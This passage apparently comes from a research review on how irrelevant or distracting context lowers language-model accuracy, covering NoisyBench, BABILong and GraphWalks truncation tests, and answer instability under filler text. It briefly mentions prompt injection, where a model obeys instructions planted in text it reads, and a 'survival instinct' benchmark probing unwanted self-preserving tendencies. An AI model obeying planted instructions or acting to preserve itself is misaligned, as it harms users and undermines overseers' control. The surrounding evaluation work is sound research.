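They also report that Codex solved every tested version of only 6% of the 100 problems. This is a strict measure because each problem had about 40 versions. Even a model with an independent 95% chance of solving each version would solve all 40 only 13% of the time.

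Newer models do much better on these problems. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, report that reasoning models remain highly accurate on them. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-Noise*, made school mathematics problems messier to resemble real users' requests, and found closed models more robust than open ones such as Llama and Qwen.

Researchers have begun to work out why an irrelevant sentence can hurt a model's performance even when it doesn't suggest a competing answer. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, put "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" and found that the model's score for "Berlin" as the next word fell by 1.1. If all other words' scores had stayed the same, this would have cut the odds of "Berlin" to about a third of what they were. Stopping about ten attention heads, roughly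 1% of the total, from reading the irrelevant text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks. The main models they studied were small and open.

In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) traced the errors that irrelevant clauses cause in the larger Llama 3.3 70B to the stage where the model selects operations, before it fills in the numbers. Strengthening certain attention heads corrected about half of the errors.

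### How NoisyBench works

Lee and colleagues extended this kind of comparison to many tasks with NoisyBench, introduced in *Lost in the Noise* in January 2026. They gave seven reasoning models 2,766 questions from eleven existing datasets under four conditions.

The clean condition has no distractors. The second adds 100 randomly chosen Wikipedia-style articles to the input, the third adds unrelated conversations between other users and a chatbot, and the fourth adds hard negatives. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the hard negatives, but the three datasets about retrieved documents already had their own.

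The distractors usually exceeded 12,000 tokens, and the chats were the longest, but those for the AIME 2025 mathematics problems were noticeably shorter. An input of this size would fill only one or two percent of a million-token context window, so NoisyBench mainly tests how well models resist noise rather than how well they handle very long inputs. It has no neutral padding, so the drops in performance from clean inputs combine the effects of length and distraction.

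Another experiment does control for length. Lee and colleagues mixed random documents, chats and hard negatives while keeping the total amount of added text constant. The mixtures lowered scores more than any single kind of distractor, and the mixture of all three lowered them the most.

### The size of the drop depends on the average

Lee and colleagues report drops of up to 80%. They averaged the eleven scores with the harmonic mean, which gives low scores much more influence than the ordinary (arithmetic) mean does:

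arithmetic mean = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₁) / 11

harmonic mean = 11 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₁)

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model, had the largest drop. It scored only 0.8% on one dataset with hard negatives, and that score alone lowers its harmonic mean from about 20 to 6.3. The table gives arithmetic means instead, with the published drops in the last column for comparison.

| Model | Clean | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives | Relative drop, hard negatives | Published drop |
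|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 | 29% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 75.8 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 57.1 | 25% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 65.6 | 61.0 | 59.8 | 21% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3 | 67.3 | 60.8 | 54.2 | 26% | 35% |
| Qwen3-30B | 63.5 | 54.4 | 53.8 | 40.5 | 36% | 41% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.7 | 49.0 | 51.4 | 40.3 | 36% | 44% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 36.2 | 37.2 | 26.8 | 45% | 81% |

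The drops are still large, at 16 to 23 points with hard negatives. Random documents lower the two Gemini models' scores by about six points each and the other models' scores by 9 to 14. The choice of average changes the result most for R1-Distill-Llama-8B with random documents, where the published drop of 64% becomes 25%.

The scoring method is also unclear. Lee and colleagues write that they usually counted a question as solved if at least one of eight attempts was right. That method can hide a large loss, because if a model's chance of success on each attempt halved from 50% to 25%, its score would fall only from 99.6% to 90%. But the published scores look more like the results of single attempts. R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 30.0% on the clean GPQA-Diamond science questions, even though they have four options and eight random guesses would include the right one 90% of the time.

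An average also hides how much the drop varies by dataset. These are the scores of two of the models:

| Dataset | What it tests | Gemini 2.5 Pro, clean | Hard negatives | gpt-oss-120b, clean | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SealQA | Hard web-search questions | 65.6 | 64.0 | 60.4 | 37.6 |
| MultihopRAG | Facts from several documents | 84.0 | 33.0 | 77.0 | 72.4 |
| MuSiQue | Facts from several passages | 87.3 | 37.4 | 85.0 | 64.3 |
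| BBEH-Mini | Logical reasoning | 70.2 | 35.2 | 53.0 | 33.6 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 87.7 | 83.2 | 93.0 | 90.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 84.4 | 69.8 | 78.2 | 73.2 |
| Self-awareness | Signs of unwanted behavior | 97.9 | 92.1 | 87.6 | 86.2 |
| Survival instinct | Signs of unwanted behavior | 84.4 | 82.5 | 84.7 | 67.1 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 94.0 | 60.5 | 93.0 | 74.4 |
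| TauBench retail | Customer service with tools | 74.8 | 25.2 | 67.8 | 25.4 |
| TauBench airline | Customer service with tools | 52.0 | 44.0 | 49.2 | 34.0 |

Five datasets (MultihopRAG, MuSiQue, BBEH-Mini, BBQ and TauBench retail) account for about 86% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's total loss. Gemini lost fewer than five points on the mathematics problems, which also had the shortest distractors, but DeepSeek-R1-0528 fell from 76.0% to 41.4% on them.

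On BBQ, random documents lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score only from 94.0% to 90.0% and DeepSeek-R1-0528's from 93.0% to 87.0%. Lee and colleagues cite much larger falls, to 60.5% and 33.7%, as evidence that even random text can make a model misbehave, but in their own table those lower scores come from hard negatives. The results for two smaller models support the claim better. With random documents, Qwen3-4B fell from 82.0% to 54.0% and R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 73.0% to 52.6%. On a separate test of harmful requests, random documents made Gemini 2.5 Pro safer, raising the share it refused from 38% to 49%.

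### Does the best model on clean inputs stay the best?

The models' ranking on clean inputs mostly stays the same when distractors are added. With hard negatives, gpt-oss-120b rises from third place to first in the published averages, and the other six models keep their order. It also comes first by arithmetic mean, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1-0528 practically tied for second. Random chats don't change the arithmetic-mean ranking. With random documents, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1-0528 swap second and fourth places.

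The rise of gpt-oss-120b comes from two datasets, MultihopRAG and MuSiQue. Across the other nine, Gemini 2.5 Pro still leads with hard negatives, 61.8 to 57.9. MultihopRAG and MuSiQue come with their own hard negatives, so the result should be more relevant to real retrieval systems than if Gemini had written them.

But the MultihopRAG scores look odd. With hard negatives, five of the seven models scored between 26% and 33%, while gpt-oss-120b scored 72.4% and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 63.3%. Lee and colleagues ran those two models, and no others, through the same outside hosting service. In a later experiment, they report a starting score of 61.0% for Qwen3-30B on this dataset with hard negatives, compared with 28.0% in the main results. A difference in set-up could therefore account for part of the gap between the models, and so for the change at the top of the ranking.

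Some other evidence suggests that models that reason better are not always more robust. *QMFOL* (2026) tested models on logic puzzles with up to 20 irrelevant rules. Qwen3.5-27B reasoned better than DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode but was less robust to the added rules. Input length explained little of the losses on this test. In a control for the longer input, Qwen3-32B scored 75.69%, compared with 76.74% without distractors.

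Within one family, larger models tend to be more robust. Lee and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and found that the drops generally shrank as size increased. The main improvement came between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the 14B and 32B models performed almost identically.

### Do the hard negatives resemble real noise?

Lee and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write long, verbose documents intended to make each problem harder without changing its answer. The model then checked its own work, which removed 2.7% of the samples. It also rechecked answers that an automatic checker had marked wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the models tested, so its other roles could have affected its score in either direction.

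Some of the published examples suggest the filter was too lenient. In one BBQ question, two parents named Noor and Miguel refuse to sign a permission slip, and the model must say which of them strictly obeys their husband. The right answer is that there is not enough information. The distractor contained stories about the same people, including one in which Noor accepts her husband's view, and the model chose Noor. That answer could be biased, or it could be a reasonable reading of stories the model had no reason to treat as irrelevant. Some of the 33-point fall on BBQ may therefore come from distractors that changed the evidence.

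In TauBench, the model under test has to help a customer played by another language model, which follows a script. The published example of a hard negative addresses the customer, describing "your frequent flyer status" and promotional emails that "you" received. If such text was added to the script, it may have confused the simulated customer rather than the model under test. This would help explain why the four strongest models all lost between 37 and 50 points on the retail questions.

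Generated distractors can also be too mild. On AIME 2025, they were essays about the concepts in each problem, and gpt-oss-120b lost only three points. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested how errors already in the context affect models, a situation an agent could easily encounter when it rereads its own earlier work. On selected AIME 2024 problems, gpt-oss-120b scored 66.3% when it answered directly and 43.8% with errors in its context. The smaller gpt-oss-20b fell from 51.9% to 17.5%.

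The losses in NoisyBench are thus a poor guide to how much any particular system would lose. The effect can be much smaller when the hard negatives are real documents found by search. In MUDDLE, which used such documents, the largest loss was about six points. For a chatbot, the random chats are probably the most realistic of the generated or sampled conditions, because users change the subject within a conversation. The random chats lowered the seven models' arithmetic means by 13–23%.

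### Agents and longer reasoning

Lee and colleagues also tested the models as agents with tools such as a retriever and a calculator. The agents did better than the models alone on clean inputs, but worse with any kind of distractor. They tended to treat distractors as reliable evidence and carry wrong ideas from one step into the next. They also called the retriever repeatedly, which brought in more irrelevant text. A clean test could therefore lead a developer to choose an agent where a simpler system would work better.

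*AgentNoiseBench* (2026) found that the effect of noise depends on the task and on where the noise comes from. On a newer version of TauBench, GPT-4.1's score fell from 0.56 to 0.30 with noisy tools, but only to 0.50 with noisy users. On search tasks, noisy tools made little difference to GPT-4.1 (0.29 and 0.27) or DeepSeek-V3 (0.21 and 0.22). Noisy tools may also give wrong or incomplete information, so distraction may not be the only cause of these losses.

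Lee and colleagues sampled five answers to each question, sorted them by length and compared their accuracy. Longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy on every dataset they tested with hard negatives as distractors. Without distractors, it was associated with higher accuracy on MuSiQue and TauBench retail.

The five answers were to the same question, so harder questions can't explain this pattern. But the comparison doesn't show that length caused the errors, since a confused model may write more. Gema and colleagues, whose method Lee and colleagues borrowed, also ran a version in which they asked models to use more or less reasoning. In a typical question, they mentioned an apple and an orange, added some irrelevant probabilities and asked how many fruits there were.

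Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as its reasoning became longer, whether or not the researchers controlled the length. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its reasoning became longer, but only when the researchers did not control the length. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable in both cases. Extra reasoning therefore seems to lower accuracy in some models, while in others it may only be a sign of confusion.

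This seems to conflict with Rodionov and colleagues' finding that irrelevant text makes models reason less, but the kind of text probably explains the difference. Lee and colleagues found that models wrote more when distractors resembled the question, but slightly less when they were longer. Shakespeare's plays are long and obviously irrelevant, so a model can dismiss them with little checking, while a hard negative needs to be checked and the model can make mistakes in the process.

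### Can training close the gap?

Shi and colleagues found that simple remedies helped when a problem contained a single irrelevant sentence. Telling Codex to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%, and taking the most common of 20 answers raised it to 88.1%. On NoisyBench, a prompt designed for finding information in long inputs made little difference for most models. Three methods that automatically rewrite prompts or manage the context did not help noticeably either, partly because they rely on language models that the noise can also mislead.

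Lee and colleagues then trained three of the models on a separate set of noisy examples. They tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it earns a reward for a correct final answer. They added a second reward, called RARE, for finding the useful part of the input. The model earns it by writing the helpful text, copied or paraphrased, between two markers, and a judge model compares this with a reference. The table gives arithmetic means over the eleven datasets with hard negatives.

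| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward for answer | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.4 | 25.2 | 40.8 | 42.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.8 | 34.7 | 39.7 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.3 | 33.7 | 50.8 | 52.7 |

Reinforcement learning helped the two smaller models a lot, but most of their gain came from the ordinary reward. RARE added two or three points for each model. The published gain of 306% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B again results from using the harmonic mean. By the arithmetic mean, its score rose by 58%.

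The gains for the Qwen models are hard to interpret because their starting scores don't match the main results. With random documents, Qwen3-4B scored 60.0% on AIME 2025 in the main results but 18.7% before training in this experiment, although Lee and colleagues describe it as the same model. Training with both rewards raised its score to 28.8%, still less than half of the main result. A tighter limit on answer length might explain the discrepancy. The published average for this model after training with random documents is also wrong. The harmonic mean of its eleven scores is 44.7, not 55.5, so the gain is 25% rather than 55%.

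Lee and colleagues report that training with RARE raised scores on clean inputs as well as noisy ones, so higher noisy scores alone do not show that the gap narrowed. Part of the gain is a general improvement, as it was for the BERT system trained on misleading sentences in 2019. Filtering also seems to have improved, since the share of reasoning that went wrong because of distractors fell steadily during training. But the training distractors came from the same generation procedure as most of the hard negatives in the test, and a model might do less well with other kinds of noise.

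Other training studies report mixed results. *LongR* (2026) rewarded a model for consulting the document, but in a needle test that model cited about as many distractors as one trained only on final answers. *LongTraceRL* (2026) took more realistic distractors from a search agent's records and rewarded the model for intermediate steps. It reports better results than existing training methods on five long-context benchmarks, across three model families. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with strong distractors and found improvements on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of problem. In *GSM-Noise*, using reinforcement learning to train models to clean up a noisy problem before solving it raised scores by 3–25%, compared with 2–12% from prompting alone.

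The report on Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* shows how training can also create the weakness. The developers extended the model's context window with synthetic questions whose answers were always in the supplied documents, and the model learned to rely too heavily on the documents it received. They blame this over-reliance for the 30–40% relative drop in accuracy that irrelevant documents caused on factual questions. With such a drop, a model that could answer 70% of the questions from memory would answer only 42–49%.

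The test may exaggerate the problem. The model saw four worked examples before each question, and in the condition with documents, each example came with documents that supported its answer. The model had therefore just seen four cases in which relying on the documents was right. Still, training on questions with irrelevant documents cut the drop to 10%, which suggests that most of the drop came from a habit learned in training rather than an inability to ignore irrelevant text.

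## Taking the distractors out: tests on models of 2026

A tester can start with a long test and take distractors out, instead of adding them to a short one. If accuracy rises, the removed text had been lowering it. Mohsen Arjmandi did this in August 2026 in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, mainly with two artificial benchmarks, BABILong and GraphWalks.

*BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) scatters the sentences of short stories from bAbI, an older set of tasks, through the text of books. Each story is a series of simple facts, such as "Mary traveled to the office", and a typical question is where Mary is. The facts stay in order because a later move cancels an earlier one. The first three tasks require one, two and three facts. To say where the milk is, for example, a model may need to know that Mary picked it up and then went to the hallway.

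Besides the book text, models must also ignore unneeded facts. A two-fact question comes with up to 68 facts and a three-fact question with up to 320, so most of the facts in a long story do not help. These unneeded facts look just like the evidence, unlike the book sentences. Even without any book text, the models Kuratov and colleagues tested had a median accuracy of 99% on one-fact questions, 64% on two-fact questions and 38% on three-fact questions.

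As *TrajLong* (2026) describes it, GraphWalks gives the model a long list of one-way links between points called nodes. In one type of question, the model must name the nodes it can reach from a given node by following links. If the list contains A→B, B→C and D→E, a search from A reaches B after one step and C after two. The link D→E is irrelevant because no path from A leads to D. All the links have the same format, but the irrelevant ones never begin with a node that the model has to look up.

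### Two ways to shorten an input

Arjmandi shortened each input to 75%, 50% and 25% of its length in two ways. The first method cut the middle, whatever it contained, and kept the beginning and end. The second removed only irrelevant text. In BABILong, it removed book text and kept every fact. In GraphWalks, it removed links that start from nodes the search cannot reach.

The BABILong test had 240 questions, 20 for each of the first three tasks at each of four input lengths. The GraphWalks test had 50 questions, scored by F1 on the nodes the model named. The table gives the scores on full inputs, out of 100, and the change in points when a quarter of the input remained.

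| Model | BABILong, full | Middle cut | Irrelevant text removed | GraphWalks, full | Middle cut | Irrelevant links removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6 | −13.8 | +8.3 | 53.8 | −35.2 | +8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5 | −17.5 | +10.4 | 70.0 | −42.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5 | −43.3 | +0.8 | 70.1 | −40.7 | −4.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3 | −61.3 | +1.7 | 66.0 | −39.7 | +4.0 |

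Cutting the middle lowered every score because it deleted evidence. Fewer than 1% of the BABILong inputs kept all their facts, and the answer could still be worked out in only 26% of GraphWalks cases. Some BABILong inputs had no book text, so the cut removed only facts. On two-fact questions with these inputs, Opus 4.7's score fell from 90% to 10%.

Removing only irrelevant text gave Haiku 4.5 20 more correct answers on BABILong and Sonnet 4.6 25 more, both statistically significant gains. Opus 4.7 gained two correct answers and GPT-5.5 gained four. On GraphWalks, none of the changes was significant. Haiku's score there rose by 8.3 points, but its scores in two runs on the same full inputs differed by 4.4 points.

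### Do stronger models still have a gap?

Arjmandi explains the small gains of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 by saying that they were already doing as well as they could with the full input. If so, a clean test would not overestimate them, at least with this kind of filler. The evidence supports this explanation fairly well for GPT-5.5 but not for Opus 4.7.

The averages understate the effect of removing text, because 60 of the 240 BABILong questions had no book text to remove. If scores on those 60 did not change, the gains on the other 180 were about 11 points for Haiku, 14 for Sonnet, 1 for Opus and 2 for GPT-5.5. The overall pattern stays the same.

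A more serious problem is that the shortened inputs still contained filler. An input of 32,000 tokens still has about 8,000 after the cut, and when the story has only a few facts, nearly all of those tokens are book text. The difference between the full and shortened inputs is therefore only part of the oracle gap, as with the selected text in *CoRA-Bench*.

Opus 4.7's scores at different lengths show why this matters. Each figure is the percentage correct out of 20 questions.

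| Facts needed | Length of book text added | Full input | A quarter kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | None | 100 | 100 |
| One | To 8,000 tokens | 95 | 100 |
| One | To 32,000 tokens | 100 | 95 |
| Two | None | 90 | 90 |
| Two | To 32,000 tokens | 40 | 35 |
| Three | To 32,000 tokens | 50 | 45 |

On one-fact questions, the book text made almost no difference. On two-fact questions, Opus 4.7 answered 18 of 20 correctly without book text but only eight of 20 in inputs of 32,000 tokens. (In another run on the same long inputs, it answered seven.) Treating the two sets of questions as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is:

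√((0.9 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 20) ≈ 0.13

The 50-point drop is almost four times that, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Opus 4.7 was not doing as well as it could on the full inputs, but removing three-quarters of the text did not restore the lost performance.

This may be because the first few thousand tokens of filler do most of the harm. *The First Drop of Ink* found this effect with hard negatives in some models, and removing most of the hard negatives also left many in the input. Arjmandi did not use neutral padding, so the drop could come from length or from distraction.

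Any hidden gap for GPT-5.5 would have to be much smaller. Its lower score on the full inputs was 92.1%, or 19 wrong answers. Even if book text caused all 19, the loss on the 180 questions with book text would be under 11 percentage points. But GPT-5.5 could write up to 2,048 tokens, including its reasoning, while the Claude models had a limit of 256, so some of its advantage over Opus 4.7 may come from being able to reason at greater length.

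The two smaller Claude models also scored low, possibly because of how answers were graded. Haiku 4.5 got only 47 of all 240 questions right, while a model that matched the 2024 medians would get about 40 right on just the 60 questions asked without book text. Arjmandi counted an answer as correct only if its first line, after some tidying of the text, exactly matched the expected answer. A model that began with an explanation could be marked wrong even if the right answer came later. If shorter inputs led to shorter replies, part of the gain from removing text would come from the format of the replies, as it did when random passages seemed to help in *The Power of Noise*.

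The filler was also easy to tell apart from the facts. Arjmandi's program found the facts by looking for a small set of verbs, four names, six places and three objects, a method that wouldn't work on real search results. In NoisyBench, hard negatives lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 23 points, and very little in an old book resembles them.

BABILong's nearest equivalent to hard negatives is its unneeded facts, and the program kept all of them. A perfect retriever would drop those facts and the remaining book text, so its benefit could exceed the upper limit that Arjmandi infers from careful removal. For Opus 4.7 on two-fact questions, that benefit could be at least 50 points, the gap between its scores on the long inputs and on those without book text.

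The inputs were also short, with a median of about 7,000 tokens for BABILong and 68,000 for GraphWalks. The BABILong inputs in *CoRA-Bench* were far longer, and BM25 selection helped Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite considerably on them. Enough easy filler can apparently still harm a small model.

### Conversations and counting

Arjmandi also tested the three Claude models on MRCR, a test in which a long conversation contains several similar requests and the model must reproduce the reply to one of them. For example, a user might ask for several poems on the same subject, then ask the model to repeat the second. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the model's text matches the original reply.

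Careful removal kept the similar requests and their replies and dropped other turns. With a quarter of the conversation left, Haiku 4.5's score rose by 0.198, Sonnet 4.6's fell by 0.112 and Opus 4.7's fell by 0.060. Only Sonnet's change was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Arjmandi suggests that the dropped turns contained context that helped Sonnet, in which case they were not pure distractors. The test did not include GPT-5.5.

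These results give little support to the idea that removing unneeded text generally helps. But every version included the replies most likely to be confused with the right one, so the test doesn't measure how much harm those replies do.

A fourth benchmark, Oolong, asks questions such as which label is most common in a list. Every item counts toward the answer, so there are no distractors to remove. Arjmandi instead shortened the list and recomputed the correct answer for the remaining items. Cutting the list to a quarter of its length changed the Claude models' scores by between −5.5 and +2.7 points, and none of the changes was significant.

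Arjmandi uses Oolong to check the method, but the result also bears on length. The original lists were up to 131,000 tokens long and contained only relevant text, and shortening them did not help. This is some evidence that length does not have a large effect on these models. The evidence would be stronger if the models were known to do well on the task, because a model that mostly guesses would also score about the same at every length.

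The newest models have not been tested this way. Arjmandi's paper came out three months before Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026), so it covers neither model. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks that model first of 74 for general ability and lists a context window of one million tokens, more than a hundred times the median BABILong input. Arjmandi's study also does not cover GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, or any Gemini, Llama or Qwen model.

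### How long older findings last

Results from older models may say little about newer ones. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026 by eight developers. For each finding, they repeated the original set-up and fitted a trend line to show how the effect changed with a model's release date. They then compared the fitted effect in September 2026 with the original one:

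relative effect = fitted effect in September 2026 / effect in the original paper

A finding counted as "expired" if a fifth or less of its effect remained. By this rule, 22 findings (44%) had expired. Another 17 (34%) had weakened, eight had persisted, and three had become stronger.

One of the expired findings is that models have trouble finding facts in the middle of long inputs. If the original effect were GPT-3.5-Turbo's 22-point difference in *Lost in the Middle*, "expired" would mean a fitted difference of 4.4 points or less. This agrees with the small differences that Li and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4.

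The oracle gap may not have expired along with the position effect, because a model can have a large gap without a position effect. Queen and Zou's rule also applies to the trend across models, so an effect can expire overall and still be strong in some models.

Two of the weakened findings involve related skills. One is difficulty with questions that require two steps, the same type on which Opus 4.7 lost the most in BABILong. The other is susceptibility to prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions planted in the text it reads. Distraction is a different failure from prompt injection, but both occur because a model gives weight to text it should ignore.

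Slow publication adds to the problem of outdated results. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on the study, Turner (2026) cites a paper from April 2026 that drew conclusions about generative AI from tests of GPT-4o, a model released in 2024. Several of the largest oracle gaps, such as the 41 points that Llama 3.1 70B lost on LongMemEval, also come from models of that age or older.

### No change on average, but different answers

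Irrelevant text can change a model's answers even when the oracle gap is zero. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly on clean inputs, and adding irrelevant text makes five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right. The model still scores 80, so the gap is zero, but ten answers have changed. Someone who relied on the model for the 80 questions it had answered correctly on clean inputs would now get five wrong answers.

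Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, looked for such changes by putting about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before questions from four datasets. The words contained no facts or rival answers, so they were close to neutral padding. Most of the models answered without reasoning first, and the others used their lowest reasoning setting.

For each question, Zhang and colleagues calculated the change in the share of correct answers when the made-up words were present. They then averaged these changes in three ways:

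average change = mean of the changes, with losses negative and gains positive

instability = mean size of the changes, ignoring their direction

worst-tail loss = mean loss among the 10% of questions with the worst changes

In the example with 100 questions, the average change is zero and the instability is 10 points. The worst tenth consists of the five questions that went from right to wrong and five that did not change, so the worst-tail loss is 50 points.

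Running each question once cannot show that the added text caused the changes, because models often give different answers to the same question. Suppose the text has no effect, but on 20 of the 100 questions the model has a 50% chance of being right each time. For each of those questions, there is a 50% chance that one of two attempts will be right and the other wrong, so about ten answers will change, on average five in each direction, as in the first example.

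Running each question 20 times with the text and 20 times without it separates real changes from guessing. If the text makes the model fail a question, the model might be right in all 20 runs without it and in none of the 20 with it. If the model is guessing, it will be right in about ten runs each way, and the two counts will typically differ by two or three. Across the 100 questions, chance alone would then produce an instability of about 2.5 points, compared with 10 points for real changes.

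Zhang and colleagues ran each question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, using ten different sets of made-up words twice each. To estimate how much instability was due to chance, they repeatedly drew two groups of answers from the runs without added text and compared them. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, this estimate was 2.1 points. The measured instability was 6.7 points, which leaves 4.6 for the effect of the added text. The table gives results for MMLU-Pro, with chance subtracted from the last two columns.

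| Model | Accuracy without added text | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average accuracy barely changed, but its accuracy on the worst tenth of questions fell by about 16 points. Across eight models and four datasets, the average changed by three points or less in 29 of the 32 model-dataset pairs. The largest exceptions were a loss of 5.9 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on factual questions and a gain of 8.5 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on science questions.

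Choosing the worst tenth of questions tends to pick ones on which the model was unlucky, which exaggerates the loss unless the tester corrects for it. As a second check, Zhang and colleagues used half the runs to choose the worst questions and the other half to measure the loss. This gave losses of 29.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 12.0 for GPT-5.5, slightly more than the figures in the table. The same questions tended to change in both halves, which is strong evidence that the effect is real.

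Arjmandi's results for Opus 4.7 on BABILong may hide a similar pattern. The net gain was two answers, but the width of the confidence interval implies that about 26 of the 240 answers changed, roughly 14 for the better and 12 for the worse. Each question had only one run per condition, and Opus 4.7 does not allow the setting that makes answers least random, so many of these changes could be due to chance.

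The affected questions differed between models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, so removing a few fragile questions would not make a benchmark stable. For GPT-5.4, the questions affected by made-up words overlapped somewhat with those affected by random web pages or earlier questions and answers. The earlier questions and answers caused the most instability, perhaps because they looked most like the task.

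Adding even ten tokens of made-up words changed some answers. Part of the instability may therefore be a reaction to any change in the prompt, since other researchers have found that a trailing space can change an answer. Length added to the problem for GPT-5.4, whose worst-tail loss kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, but GPT-5.5's worst-tail loss levelled off after 100 tokens.

Reasoning before answering removed much of the instability. When GPT-4.1 worked step by step on MMLU-Pro, its instability fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail loss from 19.7 to 6.4. Even a low level of reasoning improved GPT-5.4 sharply, though more reasoning did not always help. At the highest level, GPT-5.4 made few new calculation errors but still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

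Training that raises clean scores can increase the instability. Google's Gemma 4 12B scored 58.5% on MMLU before the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant and 78.5% afterwards. With about 1,000 tokens of made-up words in the input, the average score changed by half a point or less in both versions, but the worst-tail loss was 24.5 points before the training and 40.7 points afterwards.
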